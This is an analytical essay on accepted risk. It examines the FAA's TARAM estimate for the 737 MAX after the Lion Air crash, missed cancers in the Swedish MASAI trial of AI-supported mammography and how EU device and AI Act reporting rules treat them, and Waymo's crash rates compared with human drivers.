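On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. It reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser but did not mention MCAS. Boeing told airlines about MCAS a few days later. The FAA later explained that it had left the name out of the directive because it did not appear in pilots' manuals and might have confused them in an emergency. The FAA's written answers are printed in *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of a hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

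FAA staff then estimated the remaining risk with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), the agency's method for judging faults in aircraft already in service. They completed the analysis on 3 December, FlightGlobal reported. In simplified form, the calculation multiplies four numbers:

N = A × T × f × p

N is the expected number of fatal crashes, A is the number of aircraft, T is the service life in years, f is how often a sensor fault sets off MCAS per aircraft per year, and p is the share of crews who fail to recover.

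1. The eventual fleet was 4,800 aircraft.
2. The House report gives a service life of 30 years, which makes 144,000 aircraft-years of flying. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the life at about 45 years.
3. FAA assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to recover, even though all of them would have the emergency directive.
4. The result was 15.4 fatal crashes and about 2,921 deaths, including some people on the ground.

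The assumed frequency of sensor faults follows from these figures. If 1 activation in 100 ends in a crash, 15.4 crashes require 1,540 activations. Over 144,000 aircraft-years, this is about one activation every 94 years of an aircraft's service, or one every 140 years if the service life is 45 years.

The result was far above 0.02, the level beyond which FAA must issue at least an airworthiness directive, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, compared the result with the usual standard for certifying an aircraft, under which a failure that could destroy the plane should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If each MAX flew 3,000 hours a year, 15.4 crashes would mean one every 28 million hours, about 36 times as often as the standard allows.

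### How flying continued

The FAA did not regard 15 crashes as acceptable. By its own account, when it issued the directive it had already decided that Boeing must redesign MCAS, and it expected the new software by July 2019. The original safety argument therefore no longer held, and the FAA relied instead on a narrower one, that the MAX was safe enough for a few months because pilots now knew what to do.

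The calculation makes the months from December to July look fairly safe. About 240 MAX aircraft were in service at the time of the Lion Air crash, and 387 by the following March. If the fleet averaged 400 aircraft from December to July, the FAA's figures imply about 2.5 activations. The table uses the Poisson formula to show how the risk depends on the crews.

| Share of crews who fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of at least one crash by July 2019 |
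|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 71% |

Even the risk in the first row is not obviously tolerable. At about 190 deaths per crash, a 2.5% chance of a crash amounts to nearly five expected deaths in seven months, which the FAA would have had to weigh against the cost and disruption of grounding the fleet. The case for letting the aircraft fly is very weak in the second row and nonexistent in the third, so the decision depended almost entirely on the figure of 1 in 100.

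### The first crash as evidence about pilots

The Lion Air crash also provided more evidence about that figure than about any other part of the calculation. Faulty sensor readings were known to have set off MCAS on two flights, and one of the two crews had lost control. If only 1 crew in 100 fails, the chance of exactly one failure in two flights is about 2%. If half of all crews fail, it is 50%. The outcome is therefore about 25 times as likely under the pessimistic figure as under 1 in 100, and a failure rate of 1 in 10 would make it about 9 times as likely. DeFazio made the same point more simply at the hearing, saying that after the first crash the success rate was 50%.

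Two flights are a small sample, and investigators looked at them only because one ended in a crash. The FAA's figures suggest that few other crews could have had an activation and recovered without anyone recording it. Between the MAX's first passenger flight in May 2017 and the Lion Air crash, the growing fleet accumulated roughly 170 aircraft-years, enough for about two activations at the sensor failure rate the FAA assumed. Dozens of unnoticed recoveries are unlikely unless sensors failed much more often than that, which would also have been a concern.

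A better defence of the figure is that FAA was estimating how crews would respond after receiving the directive, whereas the Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS. Pilots who know about a danger probably handle it better. But Boeing had made the same kind of assumption when it designed the aircraft, expecting crews to quickly recognise the fault as a runaway stabiliser while several other alarms were going off. The only new support for this assumption was a written reminder that did not name MCAS. FAA could have given ordinary airline crews the directive, put them in a simulator and counted how many recovered in time. If even 5 of 50 had failed, FAA could not have defended its estimate of 1 in 100.

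TARAM did not prompt analysts to run such a test. Congress ordered an independent review of the method, and the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found "no apparent mechanism" in it for properly assessing how reliable crews are. The FAA's handbook also had no guidance on uncertainty, so analysts did not have to report how much the result would change if an assumption was wrong. The reviewers did not judge the MAX calculation because FAA managers declined to discuss it with them.

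### The second crash

The exposure FAA had accepted kept growing. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes. In late November 2018 a Boeing official told the pilots' union that the software fix might take about six weeks, but by early December FAA expected it the following July. The MAX was still grounded when the House report came out in September 2020.

Although pilots were now the main safeguard, Boeing proposed in January 2019 that those moving to the MAX from the previous 737 learn about MCAS from written material alone. It told the FAA that the differences MCAS introduced did not affect pilots' skills or flight safety. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that written material might not be enough.

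Nine days later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Hamilton (2022), in *NTSB issues critique of Ethiopia's final report of Boeing 737 MAX*, notes that this accident also began when MCAS reacted to a failed sensor. Three crews were now known to have faced the fault, and two of them had crashed.

The FAA still did not ground the fleet at once. By 12 March, China, Britain, France, Germany and many other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA's acting head said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded it the next day, after Boeing called with new information. For two days the agency had in effect asked for proof that the aircraft was dangerous, although its own staff had concluded months earlier that the design was unsafe and that only the pilots' reactions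 made it tolerable. A second crash so similar to the first was already strong evidence that the agency could not rely on those reactions.

### The explanations and the reviews

FAA's explanations were not entirely consistent. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency after the crashes, told the House committee that FAA had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it did the analysis. He later said in written answers that FAA had known after the accident that a faulty sensor led MCAS to force the nose down. He also said that TARAM was only one of the tools FAA used, and that the agency would never accept a risk of further accidents without acting immediately. FAA did start work on the directive and the redesign before it finished the analysis, but neither removed the danger in the months before the new software was ready.

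An FAA representative quoted in Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'* said that such analyses often exaggerate the risk that a defect causes. In this case the FAA's assumed frequency of sensor faults was about right, but the agency was too optimistic about the crews. By 10 March 2019 the fleet had accumulated roughly 280 aircraft-years, which at the FAA's implied rate should have produced three activations, and three are known. That is too few to confirm the rate, especially as two came from the same aircraft, but there is no sign that the rate was exaggerated.

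According to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, Boeing said that it and the FAA had "both agreed", on the basis of rigorous safety processes, to reinforce pilot procedures first and update the software afterwards. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, also defended the decision. When committee staff asked him whether the reliance on a single sensor and the other problems discovered after the Lion Air crash had raised red flags, he said no, because the flight deck was designed on the basis that pilots would intervene.

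The House staff accused both organisations of gambling with public safety. They suspected that far more than 1 crew in 100 would fail, because a Boeing test pilot had responded too slowly. They also could not establish which senior officials had seen the calculation. A review board of specialists in Seattle discussed the calculation three times between November 2018 and February 2019, but Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details. In February he described the Lion Air crash to two committee chairmen as a "one-off". Neither the FAA nor Boeing published the analysis, so passengers and airlines could not judge the risk for themselves. It is therefore doubtful that anyone with enough authority knowingly accepted this risk before people were exposed to it.

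The staff report is partisan, but expert reviewers also criticised the reliance on pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, recommended designing hazards out of aircraft and "minimizing reliance on pilot action" (JATR, 2019). The FAA's later summary of its review lists flight crew recognition and response among the MAX's safety issues, alongside the single sensor and the repeated commands.

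Michael Stumo's daughter, Samya Rose, died on the Ethiopian flight. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *Statement of Michael Stumo* (Stumo, 2020), he allowed that people could argue about what Boeing and the FAA had known before the first crash, but said there was no excuse after it. This distinction is sound, because the FAA had approved the aircraft without seeing the evidence that undermined Boeing's assumption. After the crash in October 2018, the FAA had reason to doubt that assumption, and it had a calculation by which any serious doubt made flying indefensible.

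The software Boeing eventually developed compares readings from the two sensors, both of which had been on the aircraft from the start, and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limits how far the system can push the nose down. The FAA required the new software, along with revised crew procedures and a test of the sensors, before each MAX could return to service.

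## Diagnostic AI and diseases missed within the stated error rate

Suppose a woman goes for breast screening at a clinic where AI helps radiologists read mammograms. The clinic gives her the all-clear, but fourteen months later she finds a lump that turns out to be cancer. The clinic knew beforehand that screening with this software misses about one cancer in five. That error rate comes from a randomised trial that measured how the software and radiologists perform together, whereas the FAA had only assumed how often pilots would fail to recover a MAX.

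### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of the MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading mammograms, and later excluded 19. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, the standard method. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10 and one read the rest, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. It also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

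The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial set out to show that AI support would not raise this rate by more than 20%. The table combines the trial's results with the detection rates in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

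| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the group without AI, so the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI support may therefore have prevented a third of the interval cancers or added almost a fifth, and the trial only just ruled out the 20% increase. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly get the all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44%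 lower with AI.

### From sensitivity to missed cancers

The number of missed cancers depends on the sensitivity and on how many women have cancer:

m = c × (1 − s)

Here m is the number of missed cancers per 1,000 women, c is the total number of cancers per 1,000 women, found or missed, and s is the sensitivity. With AI, c was 7.95, so m = 7.95 × 0.195 = 1.55. Without AI, c was 6.76, so m = 6.76 × 0.262 = 1.77, which differs from the trial's 1.76 only because of rounding.

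Applying both sensitivities to the same number of cancers overstates the difference in missed cancers. For 7 cancers per 1,000 women, it gives 1.4 misses with AI and 1.8 without, a difference more than twice as large as the trial observed. This happens because the AI group had more diagnosed cancers in total. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light during the trial without AI. A later screening round would have caught some of them, and others might never have made the woman ill. Finding them raises the sensitivity without preventing many interval cancers.

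A safety argument for screening software should therefore state the rate of interval cancers as well as the sensitivity. Another reason to state both is that a software update can improve detection of the cancers that radiologists already find without improving detection of those they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an older and a newer version of one commercial product on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

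Those figures also suggest that not every interval cancer was "missed" at screening. If software gives the top score to fewer than half of the mammograms that precede an interval cancer, many of the others may show little to find, and some tumours grow only after the screening. The software may have given the woman's mammogram a low score, so that only one radiologist read it. Or it may have marked the tumour, and two radiologists may have dismissed the mark. Finding out which happened would require checking the image and the software's log, because her diagnosis alone is not enough to tell.

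### One missed cancer and a cluster

If the stated sensitivity of 80.5% is correct, screening has a 19.5% chance of missing a woman's cancer. If the true sensitivity at her clinic were only 60%, the chance would be 40%. One miss is therefore weak evidence that the clinic performs worse than stated, since it is only about twice as likely at 60% sensitivity and would be only about five times as likely if the clinic missed every cancer. Unlike PML in MS patients who never took natalizumab, missed breast cancers are common however clinics screen. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's programme found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read each mammogram.

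Many misses at one clinic are much stronger evidence. At the trial's rate, a clinic that screens 10,000 women should expect 15.5 interval cancers. By the Poisson formula, the chance of 25 or more is 1.6%, and the chance of 30 or more is about 1 in 1,400. If a national programme monitors 100 such clinics, there is an 80% chance that at least one will reach 25 by bad luck, so 25 cases justify reviewing the clinic's records but not an accusation. The chance that at least one will reach 30 by bad luck is only about 7%. If a clinic reaches 30, the programme should check the X-ray equipment, the transfer of images to the software, recent updates and whether radiologists have come to rely too much on low scores.

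The comparison must also account for which women the clinic screens. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that in extremely dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see, the trial's sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. A clinic that screens many such women will miss more cancers than average even if nothing is wrong. The average can also hide a real failure. Suppose 5% of cancers occur in women who have had breast surgery, and the system finds only half of those cancers. Overall sensitivity would fall from 80.5% to 79.0%, well within the trial's confidence interval of 76.4% to 84.2%. But if a separate count of these women showed 10 misses among 20 cancers, the chance of so many misses at the stated sensitivity would be about 1 in 470.

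Interval cancers need to be counted by severity as well as in total. Of the roughly 82 in the AI group, 75 were invasive and 38 were stage T2 or above, which usually means a tumour larger than two centimetres. If a clinic had the expected number of interval cancers but most were large, the stated miss rate would not cover that outcome.

Interval cancers can take up to two years to appear, so a clinic with a faulty system may screen another 20,000 women before it has a complete count of them. Technical checks, such as rereading a sample of old mammograms after each update, can reveal a fault sooner. These checks serve the same purpose as Wagner and Carlan's indicators for driverless cars.

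### Expected harms in European device law

European law treats a single documented harm differently from a rise in the number of such harms. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days in most cases, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Article 87 exempts expected side-effects that the manufacturer has clearly documented in the product information and quantified in the technical documentation, provided they are subject to trend reporting.

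An implant that contains nickel might cause a serious allergic reaction in 1 of 200 patients. To use the exception, the manufacturer must first show that the reaction is a side-effect. *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), defines a side-effect as an unintended and unwanted "medical manifestation in the human body" that results from normal use. The MDCG is made up of representatives from all EU member states, and its guidance is not legally binding. The exception does not apply if a defect in the coating causes the reaction, because that is a malfunction.

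The product information must then clearly name the side-effect, and the technical documentation must give its frequency. MDCG adds that the side-effect must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the individual patient. If the manufacturer cannot show all this before the normal reporting deadline, it must report the case individually.

The exception does not exclude deaths, so a manufacturer could in principle leave a fatal side-effect to trend reporting if it had documented and quantified deaths of that kind. One check on this power depends on someone outside the company, such as a doctor or patient, reporting a case to the authority. The manufacturer must then explain in writing why it considers the harm expected, and the authority can demand a full report if it disagrees.

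Diagnostic tests on blood, tissue and other specimens fall under a sister law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), or IVDR. These tests harm patients mainly through wrong results, so Article 82 makes a parallel exception for "expected erroneous results". Its conditions are slightly stricter, because the manufacturer must quantify the errors in the product information as well as in the technical documentation. A laboratory can therefore see how often a test is wrong, while a surgeon may learn that the nickel implant can cause allergy but not how often. The guidance in Casus Consulting's *MDCG 2023-3 Rev. 1* (2024) says that errors outside the declared performance count as incidents and that the manufacturer must report serious ones individually.

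### How manufacturers establish a significant increase

Under Article 88 of the MDR, manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of expected side-effects over what they foresaw in their documentation. This applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and has created, or may create, unacceptable risks. Article 83 of the IVDR appears to be simpler for wrong test results, since any significant increase in them over the device's stated performance is enough. Both regulations also cover incidents that are not serious.

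Neither regulation sets a significance level or an observation period, so the manufacturer chooses the statistical method and period and records them in its plan for monitoring the product after sale. These choices largely determine what the manufacturer will detect. Suppose a blood test has a stated sensitivity of 90% but now finds only 88% of infections. Under a common rule, the manufacturer raises an alarm if a test with the stated sensitivity would have less than a 5% chance of missing at least as many infections as this one did.

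| Infected patients in the observation period | Misses expected at 90% | Misses needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm at 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 117 | 63% |

With 100 infected patients per period, the decline would usually go unnoticed. Longer periods make the comparison more reliable but delay detection. The manufacturer also has to learn of the misses, but many patients with a missed infection never find out or never tell the company. A cancer screening programme can partly solve this by linking its records to a cancer registry, but the software company may not have access to either.

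MDCG has been drafting more detailed advice. Its *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024) tells manufacturers to compare their worldwide event counts with the thresholds in their risk analysis. One of its examples of a reportable trend is a test that proves less sensitive than the manufacturer claimed. Another draft, MDCG's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, would have manufacturers report the number of events and devices for successive periods and countries. They would also have to say whether the trend affects a specific group of patients, which might reveal a failure in women who have had breast surgery.

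Under the 2024 draft, a manufacturer that finds a new kind of harm reports it if it is serious, adds it to the risk analysis and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After that, the harm counts as expected. FDA did something similar with PML in 2006, but only after a public debate. A manufacturer that updates its own file makes the same change with much less scrutiny. The trend report would also describe any change to the thresholds, so an authority should closely examine a company that raises its thresholds when harms increase.

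### Whether the exception covers a missed tumour

Software that looks for cancer in mammograms falls under the MDR because it analyses images of the body, not specimens. Its manufacturer therefore cannot use the IVDR's exception for expected erroneous results. The exception for side-effects does not fit either, because the software did not cause the tumour it missed, and MDCG says that even an unsuccessful treatment is not a side-effect. If AI missed the same cancer on a slide of biopsy tissue, the IVDR would apply and the manufacturer could treat the miss as an expected erroneous result.

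This does not settle whether the manufacturer must report each missed tumour, because the duty covers only incidents. MDCG lists misdiagnosis and delayed diagnosis as examples of indirect harm, and manufacturers must report serious indirect harm that results from an incident. That suggests a missed cancer should be reported individually. But MDCG describes a malfunction or deterioration as a failure to perform as the manufacturer intended, and software with a stated sensitivity of 80.5% can miss cancers and still perform as intended. On that view, a missed cancer is not an incident, and the manufacturer only has to record the complaint.

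The second view fits the definitions better, because MDCG's scheme classes misdiagnosis as a consequence of an incident, which doesn't make it an incident in itself. However, if the product information fails to mention that the software misses more tumours in dense breasts, that omission may itself be an incident, because the MDR's definition includes inadequate information. The manufacturer may also be unable to tell within 15 days whether a fault caused the miss. The MDR requires a report when the manufacturer is uncertain, so the manufacturer should at least check that the software processed the image properly before treating the case as an ordinary miss.

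The second view also creates a gap. If an ordinary miss is neither an incident nor a side-effect, the wording of Article 88 does not cover it, and no specific rule requires the manufacturer to look for a trend. Once the miss rate is clearly higher than stated, the device's performance has deteriorated and the manufacturer must report that. But the manufacturer will notice the increase only if it has been counting misses under its general duty to collect performance data. Regulators have long found this area difficult. Minutes from a working group hosted by the European Commission (2022) record extensive discussions about what "side-effects" covers.

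Reporting every miss would close the gap, but it would also produce many reports about software that was working normally, and a faulty update could easily go unnoticed among them. A country that screened a million women at the Swedish rate would have about 1,550 interval cancers. Under Article 87, an authority can already agree to accept periodic summaries of common, well-documented serious incidents instead of individual reports. For AI that reads medical images, these summaries should give the number of women screened as well as the number of missed cancers.

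The Commission proposed revising the MDR and the IVDR in December 2025. A clean solution would be to give the MDR an exception for expected erroneous results like the one in the IVDR, with the same duty to report trends.

American device law is stricter on paper. Part 803 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to report within 30 days that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they happened again. The rule has no general exception for expected harms, although FDA can grant exemptions. A missed cancer may therefore be reportable even if the software performs as its label claims. For drugs, by contrast, a reaction listed on the label can wait for a periodic report.

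### Two readings of the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died. These deadlines resemble those in the MDR. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health or certain other kinds of damage. It makes no exception for expected errors, so whether a provider must report a disease missed within the stated error rate depends largely on whether the miss counts as an incident or a malfunction.

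The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for consultation in September 2025, supports two answers to whether a missed diagnosis within the stated error rate is a malfunction. It describes a malfunction as a function "not performing as intended" or failing to meet the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation, and an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. If the stated performance is what matters, a system that achieves its stated sensitivity of 80% has not malfunctioned when it misses a cancer. The provider would then have to report only when the error rate rises or when a particular error has an abnormal cause.

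Other parts of the draft suggest that any harmful error counts. Its examples of incidents or malfunctions list "misclassifications" separately from "significant drops in accuracy", which would be unnecessary if a misclassification mattered only as part of a drop in accuracy. The draft also describes an AI system whose incorrect analysis of a medical image leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient, with no mention of how often the system makes such errors. Nobody intends a screening system to overlook a tumour, so a miss is arguably a function "not performing as intended".

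The draft text better supports the second reading. That reading also suits the goal of early warning, since authorities would hear of harmful errors before there was enough data to establish a trend. But Article 73 has no equivalent of trend reporting, so authorities would receive many individual cases without knowing how much the system had been used. Providers would also have to judge whether the harm would probably have been avoided without the error, which is often impossible for a single missed cancer because two radiologists without AI might have missed it too. The final guidance could resolve the conflict by having providers report errors within the stated rate only in summary form, together with the amount of use.

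The Commission does not appear to have published final guidance on serious AI incidents by early December 2026. When it opened the consultation, it expected the reporting duties to apply from August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). An amending law then came into force on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

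Whether the new dates cover Article 73 itself is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as applying to Chapter III of the Act, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. In September 2026 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Even if that date formally stands, the duty probably has little practical effect yet, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems and the rules defining those systems are in Chapter III. General-purpose models have separate incident duties.

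For most diagnostic AI, the choice between the two readings will not matter. When a high-risk system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only for breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The manufacturer of mammography software would therefore deal with the woman's missed cancer under the MDR alone, even though the Commission's draft uses faulty image analysis as an example. The manufacturer might still have to report under the AI Act if the software missed cancers far more often in women of one ethnic group. The draft reserves such reports for significant interference with fundamental rights on a large scale, so the manufacturer would need to know the software's error rate for each ethnic group, which a single missed cancer could not establish.

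## Waymo's serious crashes and the rate its safety case claims

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It publishes detailed crash figures, but its public account of the service's safety case does not state what rate of deaths or serious injuries it accepts. Outsiders therefore can't check its crashes against a stated rate, as a clinic that uses AI to read mammograms can do with its missed cancers. Researchers instead compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, which is a useful standard but may not be the one Waymo uses internally.

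### Absence of unreasonable risk

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo (2023) take their definition of unreasonable risk from an ISO standard for vehicle electronics, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". They sort the sources of harm into the vehicle's design (a blind spot between sensors), its driving (passing too close to a cyclist) and the service's operation (a malicious stranger getting into a car).

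Waymo sets measurable targets, called acceptance criteria, for each group. Before it releases a software version for a particular area, reviewers compare results from road driving and simulation with those targets, and a missed target delays approval. After the release, staff monitor whether the cars perform as predicted.

Some criteria apply to the whole fleet, such as a limit on injuries per million miles. Others apply to single events, such as how well the car responds when a cyclist swerves in front of it. Favarò and colleagues want both kinds, because a fleet with an excellent injury rate can still have a fault that makes it drive badly in a particular situation. In November 2026, for example, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, Fortune reported, although Waymo said nobody was hurt. Conversely, each crash may look unavoidable when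 investigators study it alone, even though the fleet has far too many.

### A budget for each level of injury

Favarò and colleagues explain Waymo's method without giving its numbers. An earlier paper by a group from a Swedish research institute and several vehicle companies shows how a company could state such numbers. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a maximum frequency for each level of harm, from frightening another driver to denting a bumper to causing a death, with lower limits for worse harms.

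Engineers then sort every conceivable incident into types that do not overlap, such as hitting a pedestrian at less than 10 km/h and hitting one at a higher speed. For each type they estimate how often it will happen and how often it will lead to each level of harm. The total for every level has to stay within its budget:

f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ < B

B is the budget for one level of harm, such as deaths, and each f is the frequency of that harm from one type of incident. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

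| Type of incident | Incidents per 100 million miles | Share that are fatal | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow collision with a pedestrian | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Fast collision with a pedestrian | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Collision with another car | 30 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| Total | 40.5 | | 0.14 |

If the budget for deaths is 0.2 per 100 million miles, this fleet is within it. If fast collisions with pedestrians then double, total collisions rise by only about 1%, but deaths rise to 0.24 per 100 million miles and exceed the budget. A company that watched only its overall crash rate would miss the change.

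Warg and colleagues had another reason for setting limits on outcomes. The usual safety analysis for cars lists dangerous situations and estimates how often drivers meet them. A driverless car's driving style partly determines how often it meets them. For example, a car that slows down beside parked vans will seldom need to brake hard for a child. The norm therefore leaves engineers free to decide how the car should avoid harm. It also leaves open how large the budgets should be, which the proposal treats as partly a political question. A fleet could stay within its budget for deaths while killing fewer passengers and more pedestrians, unless the company also capped pedestrian deaths.

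### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. To compare them with human drivers, its researchers calculate a benchmark crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for those areas. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, they give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, they also raise the human rate to account for the 32% that people never report to the police.

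The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The rate per driver is the right one to compare with Waymo's, because a Waymo's crashes usually involve somebody outside the fleet.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
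|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals use the Poisson distribution and treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. One source of this added uncertainty is the benchmark's allowance for unreported injuries, without which the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

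The count of three serious crashes may also be incomplete. Waymo includes a crash in this row only if a police report confirms a serious injury or death, and it marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Even if six such crashes were missing, the reduction would still be 84%.

Waymo's own employees did this analysis. Their method has been peer reviewed, including for an earlier study of 56.7 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, and anyone can download the list of crashes and the mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published an outside check in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these over about 50 million driverless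 miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own result.

The two analyses differ more on individual cities. IIHS found 4% more crashes in Austin, where the sample was small, and 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The studies count different kinds of crash, which could explain much of the San Francisco gap, but Waymo's weighting of districts may also contribute. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* cites a study of San Francisco in which such weighting put the human benchmark more than 30% above the county average. The adjustment is reasonable because busy streets are more dangerous for everyone, but it can substantially change the reported reduction in crashes.

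The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that the cars in the IIHS study stayed off freeways and often drove empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the result. Quartz (2026) reported that the cars also drive only on city streets that Waymo has already mapped, so the comparison supports a claim about those streets but provides little evidence about snowy rural roads.

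The average human driver is also a lenient benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the general rate. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 73% instead of 82%.

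IIHS's main complaint was that federal rules make companies report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which works for every company but cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often than human drivers. A type of crash can also make up a larger share of a company's crashes while happening less often per mile. In Waymo's own figures, rear-end collisions make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark, yet Waymo has about half as many of them per mile as human drivers. Their share is high only because Waymo's reduction in other injury crashes, relative to human drivers, is even larger.

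### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistical test to detect a difference. By the "rule of three", a quick approximation, n miles without a death give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n deaths per mile. This is because, if the true rate is r deaths per mile, the Poisson probability of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3.

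Even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths in their 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give the US rate for 2024 as 1.20, so a record of no deaths would show only that Waymo is slightly safer than the national average. The fleet would need to drive 1.25 billion miles without a death to show that its rate is 80% lower than the national one. It drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would take almost five more years to reach 1.25 billion.

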